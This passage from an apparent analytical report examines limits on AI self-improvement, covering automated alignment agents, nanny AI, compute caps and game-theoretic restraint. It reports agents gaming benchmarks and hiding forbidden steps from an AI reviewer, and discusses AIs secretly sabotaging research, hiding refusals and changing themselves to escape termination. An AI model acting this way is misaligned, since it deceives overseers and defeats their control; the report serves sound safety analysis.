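Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the people closed 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

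The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from their results and the people could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They do show that AI can cheaply search through many methods when somebody has already defined success.

In most of the experiment, a frontier model corrected much smaller ones, whereas each AI in Armstrong's chain must judge a system more capable than itself. In one early test that was closer to this, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults after only about 2,400 training examples. Chen and colleagues caution that this does not measure alignment as a whole. Anthropic also reports that agents outperformed people at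 finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, which is nearer to what a chain would need.

The helpers need checking too. In the August experiment, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' code and rejected methods that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which they excluded. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data that imitated the benchmarks, and others hid a forbidden step to pass the automated review. The 2.4% includes only detected cheating, and a monitor built on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots. Anthropic has separately found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so testing one helper may not be enough.

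People kept some control through the benchmark, which the operating system prevented the agents from reading. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's blog, says that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The paper claims only that the evaluations were chosen in advance. Fallible people still have to choose them, and this is hardest for the problems that matter most to a chain, such as how to supervise a more capable system or find out what it knows. Chen and colleagues cite a warning that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems because flawed human judgment lets their errors through.

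Better alignment training also doesn't necessarily make a chain safer. Suppose it reduces the share of unsafe candidates from 10% to 2%. If the check still misses one in ten of them, the risk at each step falls from 1% to 0.2%. But if the agents trained the candidates on the benchmarks the makers use for the check, the remaining unsafe candidates will mostly have faults those benchmarks can't detect. If the check now misses half of them, the risk is back at 1%. The makers therefore need to keep some tests entirely separate from the research. In week-long runs on two larger models, the agents optimised for Petri itself, so a good Petri score was no longer independent evidence.

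### Making people better checkers

The makers could also try to keep up with the AI. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposes that a seed AI should have to raise human intelligence to its own next level before each round of self-improvement. The AI would design a test of whether people had become its equals, then enhance their brains until they passed. The aim is to prevent anyone from becoming superintelligent compared with anyone else. Cortese considers this balance safer than fixed goals, which he thinks may not survive repeated self-modification and would be unethical to impose on an intelligent being.

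If enhancing people worked, the chain would hardly need its intermediate AIs, because people could check every version directly. But Cortese recognises that people are much harder to change than software. An AI can edit a file, but changing a brain requires a physical method, and changing it too quickly might destroy a person's sense of being the same person. He suggests gradually replacing the brain with a computer simulation, which nobody knows how to do. If each enhancement took ten years to develop and test, the 23 steps in the earlier example would take 230 years.

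The plan also lets the AI set the test and alter the people who are supposed to check it. A dishonest AI could design an enhancement that made people better at mathematics and more inclined to trust it, and its own test would not reveal the added trust. Unenhanced people, or an independently built AI, would have to examine each enhancement first, but then less capable checkers would again be judging the work of a more capable AI. Cortese expects many equally intelligent minds to catch one another's errors, but if one AI enhanced them all, they may all make the same error.

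In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose something less drastic than changing the brain. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, and to keep people involved at every stage, from choosing problems to analysing errors. People would learn from the AI while they improved it. Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, argue that this would lead to superintelligence faster than autonomous self-improvement would, and more safely, because people would have more opportunities to steer. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiments.

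Chen and colleagues' results are some evidence against the claim about speed. Agents started from human researchers' ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no difference to performance. However, the agents in both groups had read the same human research, and the tasks came with ready-made measures of success. Weston and Foerster's case is stronger for work that requires judgment, where METR found models still weak.

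Involving people at every stage also limits how fast the research can go, just as slow experiments do, so a developer worried about rivals will be tempted to leave people out.

Those stages contribute to safety only if the people in them can tell good work from bad. Someone who works with a helpful AI every day may come to understand it better, or may only become more confident in it. The makers could find out which has happened by planting faults in the AI's work and counting how many its human partners find with and without its help. If people find the faults only when the AI points them out, they are not checking the AI.

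## Where a limit on self-enhancement could be set

Allowing self-improvement in checked steps requires a reliable check at every step. The alternative is a ceiling on every system's capability, or on something easier to measure, such as training compute. Whoever sets the ceiling has to decide what to measure and who will stop a system, or a rival developer, that exceeds it.

### An AI that holds back other AIs

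The limit could be built into the goals of an AI that also enforces it on others. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a general AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a huge number of robots. It would be strongly reluctant to change its goals or to raise its own intelligence quickly. It would also stop people from developing technology that threatened its work, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

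Goertzel, a computer scientist who works on general AI, dislikes the idea of an AI nanny but thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that nobody can halt technology and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable, yet small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, and people will become less able to spot such dangers in time. A nanny would give people more time. He expects it to be much easier to build than a self-improving AI that reliably turns out well, because a nanny hardly changes, whereas an AI that rewrites itself radically has to keep its goals through every rewrite. Building something vastly more intelligent than oneself also involves uncertainty that care cannot remove. He regards a nanny as "merely" a very difficult engineering project, which might take a couple of decades.

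Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute, suggested that building a safe nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. The ceiling does remove some of the work, because a system that doesn't rewrite itself has no successor to verify. The Löbian obstacle and the risk that adds up over a billion modifications therefore matter much less. But the system's makers still have to specify its goals, get it to adopt them, and check the result before they give it control of the world.

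Goals can also drift in a system that never edits itself, because the world changes while the wording of the goals stays the same. A system that spends two centuries following an instruction to abolish disease will have to decide whether ageing or an unusual personality counts as a disease.

Goertzel's safeguards have loopholes. Whether people oppose an action depends on how it is described, and the nanny could describe its plans in whatever way drew the least opposition. It could also divide an objectionable plan into parts that each look harmless. After fifty good years, most people might trust it so much that they objected to nothing. Goertzel wants the nanny to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals, but the same openness would let a persuasive person talk it into a misunderstanding. He concedes that it might also misinterpret the instruction to listen.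 He wrote only "Oops" in answer to the worry that someone might discover a fatal flaw after the nanny is switched on.

The proposed level of intelligence is also a problem. Goertzel describes the nanny as not too dramatically above human level, but then suggests it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, which is a much larger lead. He needs a lead of roughly that size because the nanny has to recognise dangerous inventions before they work. He compares it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees, but this puts the people who have to check the nanny before switching it on in the chimpanzees' position. A smaller lead would make the nanny easier to check, but would also make it easier for a clever group to build something without the nanny noticing.

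The ceiling isn't fixed either, since the nanny's goals discourage only rapid changes to its intelligence. If its ability grew by 1% a year, it would be about 7 times as capable after 200 years, or about 370 times at 3% a year.

Goertzel was optimistic partly because he expected general AI to come from systems such as OpenCog, whose makers write down explicit goals. He accepted that it would be harder to make a nanny from a system its designers barely understood, such as a close copy of the human brain. The language models of 2026 are more like that harder case.

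Most of these objections are to the nanny's power and its 200-year term. A cap on intelligence makes more sense as a temporary stage in development, when the makers hold a system at a fixed level, give it no control over anything important, and study it before deciding whether to continue.

### What a ceiling would measure

A limit on self-enhancement has to restrict something an inspector can measure or observe. There are several candidates, but a developer or an AI could comply with a limit on any one of them while the AI's capability kept rising.

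| What the rule limits | How capability can still rise |
|---|---|
| Scores on tests of ability | The system gains abilities that the tests leave out, or does badly on purpose |
| Training compute | Developers find better algorithms and data, or let the model think for longer |
| Speed of each copy | More copies run at once |
| Number of copies | Each copy becomes faster or more able |
| Permission to modify itself | The system learns, uses better tools, or gets someone else to make the changes |

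Test scores come closest to what the makers want to limit, but they are hard to interpret. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, compares two imaginary systems. One completes ten out of ten tasks of difficulty 100. The other completes nine out of ten tasks of difficulty 110 and fails badly at the tenth. Their average performance is almost the same, so a ceiling on the average would treat them alike, although the second system can complete harder tasks. An inspector would have to limit the hardest tasks a system ever completes, and finding rare successes takes many trials.

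Detecting small gains also takes many trials. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm that a new version of a program is 1% better than the old one, for example with 5,050 wins to 4,950. Even that is too few, because two equally good programs would produce a result at least that favourable to the new version about one time in six if there were no draws. With the same proportion of wins, it takes about 27,000 games to bring that chance below 5%. A computer can play that many games in a few days, but nobody can run 27,000 month-long research projects to check whether an AI has passed a limit.

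Limits on the system's speed and number of copies work only together, because many slow copies can do as much work as a few fast ones. A limit on the total computing power available to run the system would cover both, until a more efficient design let it do more with the same chips.

A ban on self-modification that is meant to stop a seed AI from improving itself has to explicitly cover the creation of successors. Turchin explains that a program that changes the lines it is currently executing may crash, so an AI would normally edit a copy of its code and then start the copy, which already creates a successor. A ban that covered only changes to running code would therefore prohibit something that hardly happens. The ban also has to cover outside help, since Turchin points out that an AI could hire a programmer to write a new module or offer a reward for one.

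### Thirty ways to get better

Turchin divides self-improvement into about thirty sublevels, such as faster chips, more memory, new facts, better learning methods, rewritten code and more copies of the system. He assumes each sublevel soon reaches diminishing returns and can only double the system's ability. If the gains multiply, the system's ability increases by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion, without any recursive self-improvement.

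On these assumptions, a ban that covers only some kinds of change is nearly useless. If a rule completely blocks five of the thirty sublevels, the others still multiply ability by more than 33 million. To keep the total gain below tenfold, the rule would have to block 27 of the thirty.

Turchin doesn't claim that such figures are accurate, and he calls his more detailed estimates "guestimates" whose product is not a meaningful prediction. The main evidence that gains multiply comes from computer chess, where more processors and faster processors had separate effects that multiplied. Many of the thirty sublevels also overlap. For example, an AI that learns important new facts may also be learning how to improve itself. But even if only ten are independent, doubling ability at each still gives a factor of 1,024.

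An AI confined without access to outside computers can't obtain more hardware, run many copies or read the whole internet. It could still devise better rules for its own thinking, as the program Eurisko did in the early 1980s, and Turchin guesses that learning and better rules might multiply its ability by 10 to 1,000. His suggestions for preventing recursive self-improvement include goals that forbid large changes, hidden circuit breakers that stop the system at signs of danger, encrypted source code, and physical separation of program memory from working memory. These measures target code, so a system that improves mainly by learning would get past most of them. Turchin adds that they protect only the projects that adopt them.

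### Improvement in the development process

In the seed AI argument, one system makes itself more intelligent, so the obvious place for a limit is inside that system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) thinks this picture comes from treating AI like a person. People learn by doing their work, and their abilities stay in their own heads, but AI developers can separate learning from work. They can release a model as fixed software, collect data from many copies, train a new version centrally, test it and distribute it.

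In Drexler's account, AI research speeds up because software takes over more of its tasks, such as searching for model designs or preparing training data. Each tool does a limited job, but together they can produce better tools, including ones for AI research. He expects this to allow a pace of development that is easy to control and has no obvious limit. The process could produce general agents that transform themselves, which would be dangerous, but it wouldn't need them.

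If he is right, a developer could obey a ban on self-modification and still bring about an intelligence explosion, because each released model would be far more capable than the last even though none changed its own code. An effective limit would have to cover the developer's whole operation, including which models it trains, how much of the research it automates, and who approves the next version.

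Such a process also has more places for controls than a single mind does. Some AI services can propose designs while others criticise them, and people can decide which products to release. Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor basic research without taking part in its central loop or slowing it down. But they would then have to judge work they had not done and might not understand. Drexler also acknowledges that powerful AI services could help people build dangerous agents or misuse AI in other ways.

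Developments up to 2026 support part of his account. AI companies improve their models through a large process of research, training and testing, and no single model rewrites itself. But general-purpose agents have become an important part of that process. They write much of the code, run experiments and, in Anthropic's alignment research, invent training methods. A company can therefore have a fairly controlled process that relies on agents it can't fully check.

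Turchin suggests treating an AI and the people who work on it as one self-improving organisation. His example is Google, which by 2018 had neural networks that could design other neural networks, although people still had to do many of the steps. The speed of human thought limits such an organisation, but less so as AI takes over more of the steps. This suggests that a ceiling on self-enhancement could be set by monitoring how much of the process still depends on people.

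### Proposed limits and their numbers

Compute is the usual choice for a legal limit because inspectors can count chips but have no scale for intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. The training cap is about fifty times the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A system running at the maximum permitted rate would perform 10²⁷ operations in 116 days, as many as the training cap allows. A rule that covered only training would not limit this later computation, some of which the system could use to improve itself.

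A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 is much stricter. It aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is estimated to have used. Smaller runs, down to 10²², would need monitoring. The draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because such research would gradually weaken the cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a run at the limit could match GPT-4 in less than three years. Neither Aguirre's caps nor the treaty has become law.

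AI companies have set thresholds for what their models can do in AI research. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months in a row it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as before, which is well short of fivefold, though the estimate uses a different baseline and measure. Development may continue past OpenAI's threshold once the company has adequate safeguards, so the threshold is not a permanent limit.

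*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sets no ceiling at all. It recommends four measures for companies whose AI agents do a significant share of the research:

- Staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its systems, even after it automates that work.
- The company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
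- It should quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from automated research.
- Its security should be good enough to prevent theft of critical software if rapid self-improvement becomes plausible.

A company can't enforce any of the other limits on its own systems unless it can tell when an agent has started training a model without authorisation.

Other proposals concern the rate of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Slower progress gives people more time for each check, but it sets no limit on how far a system can improve itself, because it only delays when the system reaches a given level.

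In November, OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits, and its chief scientist suggested perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a safety metric. Perplexity is precise and easy to measure, but a self-editing agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine can become a much better programmer while its language model, and therefore its perplexity, stays the same. So a limit on perplexity would need a second limit on what developers build around the model.

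### Rivals who go further

A developer that stops at a ceiling gives up what a more capable system would have earned, and its rivals may not stop. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, a developer that pauses for a year will face rivals whose systems handle tasks eight times as long. Countries have the same problem. Goertzel predicted that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow.

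How serious this is depends partly on what the ceiling forbids. Drexler argues that customers want services such as translation, design and programming, and that an autonomous agent able to improve itself adds little to their value. If so, a developer can give up such agents and still compete, and Drexler thinks safety rules are more likely to succeed when they follow the industry's existing direction. This reply works for a ban on self-modifying agents but not for a ceiling on capability, because a customer who wants a better chip design has good reason to prefer the more capable service.

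Restraint may also be rational despite competition. Salib (2024) notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI development may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side wants to stop if the other stops, than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. For example, a developer might assign 10 points to the outcome where both sides stop and 0 to the outcome where only its rival goes ahead.

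| | Value of going ahead if the rival stops | Value of going ahead if the rival also goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 6 | 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, the developer should stop if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to stop, so inspections that raise its confidence above that figure may be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone achieve nothing, because going ahead is better whatever the rival does. A penalty worth more than 3 points would make stopping better in either case. Which game the developers are playing depends on their beliefs, since those who expect to lose control of a much more capable AI will see little benefit in building it first.

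Salib is pessimistic about agreements between people, since international law offers no reliable way to enforce a promise to pause. Goertzel wanted an AI nanny to do the enforcing, but he admits that setting one up would take either a group that installed it without asking everyone else or more cooperation between powerful governments than exists today. Governments that could cooperate that closely could probably also enforce a compute cap, without giving a machine control of the world.

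Companies sometimes hold back voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model in which its tests had found faults. But that one decision is only weak evidence that a company would stop at a fixed level of capability when its latest model had passed every test.

### An AI that declines to improve itself

All these ceilings depend on people to impose them, but Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reasons not to. People worry that a more capable AI will have different goals from theirs and be better at achieving them. An AI considering whether to build a more capable successor should have the same worry.

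He tests this with an imaginary AI trained with rewards for making paper clips. The AI could give its successor a copy of its own reward formula. But that formula probably rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, so the successor would be a more capable competitor for the same metal. The AI could avoid this by having both systems share one formula and one score, or by training itself further instead of building a separate system.

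Even then, the two might want different things, because a system can learn a goal that merely went along with reward during training. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in an environment with more chests than keys. When they put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the extra keys were worthless. Similarly, the paper clip AI may have learned to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same rewards, discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The original AI would then see its successor as a dangerous failure.

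The AI couldn't easily copy its actual goals into the successor, because training has spread them across billions of numbers that it may understand no better than people do. Exact copies of the AI would start with the same goals, but they would be rivals if the goal is that *this* system should bend metal. Faster hardware seems safer, though Salib thinks a mind running at a very different speed might also come to behave differently.

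Whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align a successor with its own goals.

| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
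| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves for a while, then waits | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Align before either of the others | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the order in the top row by far the most likely, because most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. The two high-danger rows would be likely only if alignment were fairly easy, in which case people would probably solve it too. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, at least if the AIs get what they want.

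But an AI that sees the danger may still choose to improve itself. According to Turchin, an AI that wants to take over from humanity will refrain from recursive self-improvement if its current chance of success is higher than its chance after improvement multiplied by the chance that the improvement doesn't destroy it. The same reasoning applies to other goals, and to the chance that the successor keeps them. If an improved version would succeed 60% of the time and the goals have a 40% chance of surviving the improvement, the product is 24%. An AI that already has a 30% chance of success should then leave itself unchanged, while one with a 5% chance should take the risk. An AI near human level, closely watched by its makers, is more likely to be in the second position.

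An AI has more reason to take the gamble if it expects to be replaced. Salib observes that people will probably stop running an AI once they have a better one. If it will be replaced anyway, its goals may have a better chance with a successor it designed than with one people designed. Turchin likewise expects an AI to choose radical changes to itself mainly when it is at risk of termination.

As of late 2026, AI models had not refused to help develop their successors. Claude wrote most of Anthropic's new code, and one Claude model trained an unfinished version of another. This does not clearly refute Salib's argument, which concerns agents that pursue their own goals and understand what a successor might do to them. Present models may just do what their training and instructions lead them to do. They also can't yet do all of AI research alone, so they may not have reached the point at which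 he expects progress to level off. But developers have a strong incentive to train any reluctance out of their models, so it is doubtful that such reluctance would limit progress.

Salib also considers whether AIs could work together to resist improvement. The first few systems able to improve themselves might coordinate more easily than rival companies do, because there would be few of them, they could perhaps show one another their code, and they might even be identical copies. People would go on building better models, so these systems might try to stop them by corrupting data, adding faults to code or producing false results to mislead researchers. Salib suggests that this sabotage could save people from building something worse.

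For the makers of a seed AI, however, it would mean that they had already lost control of their research. They might not notice, since secret sabotage and honest failure would both look like slower progress. A system that openly refused to design its successor would be much safer, because the makers could ask for its reasons and check them. By Salib's argument, an AI would have a reason to hold back but no reason to be open about it, and if it expected its makers to overrule an open refusal, it would have a reason to hide that it was holding back.
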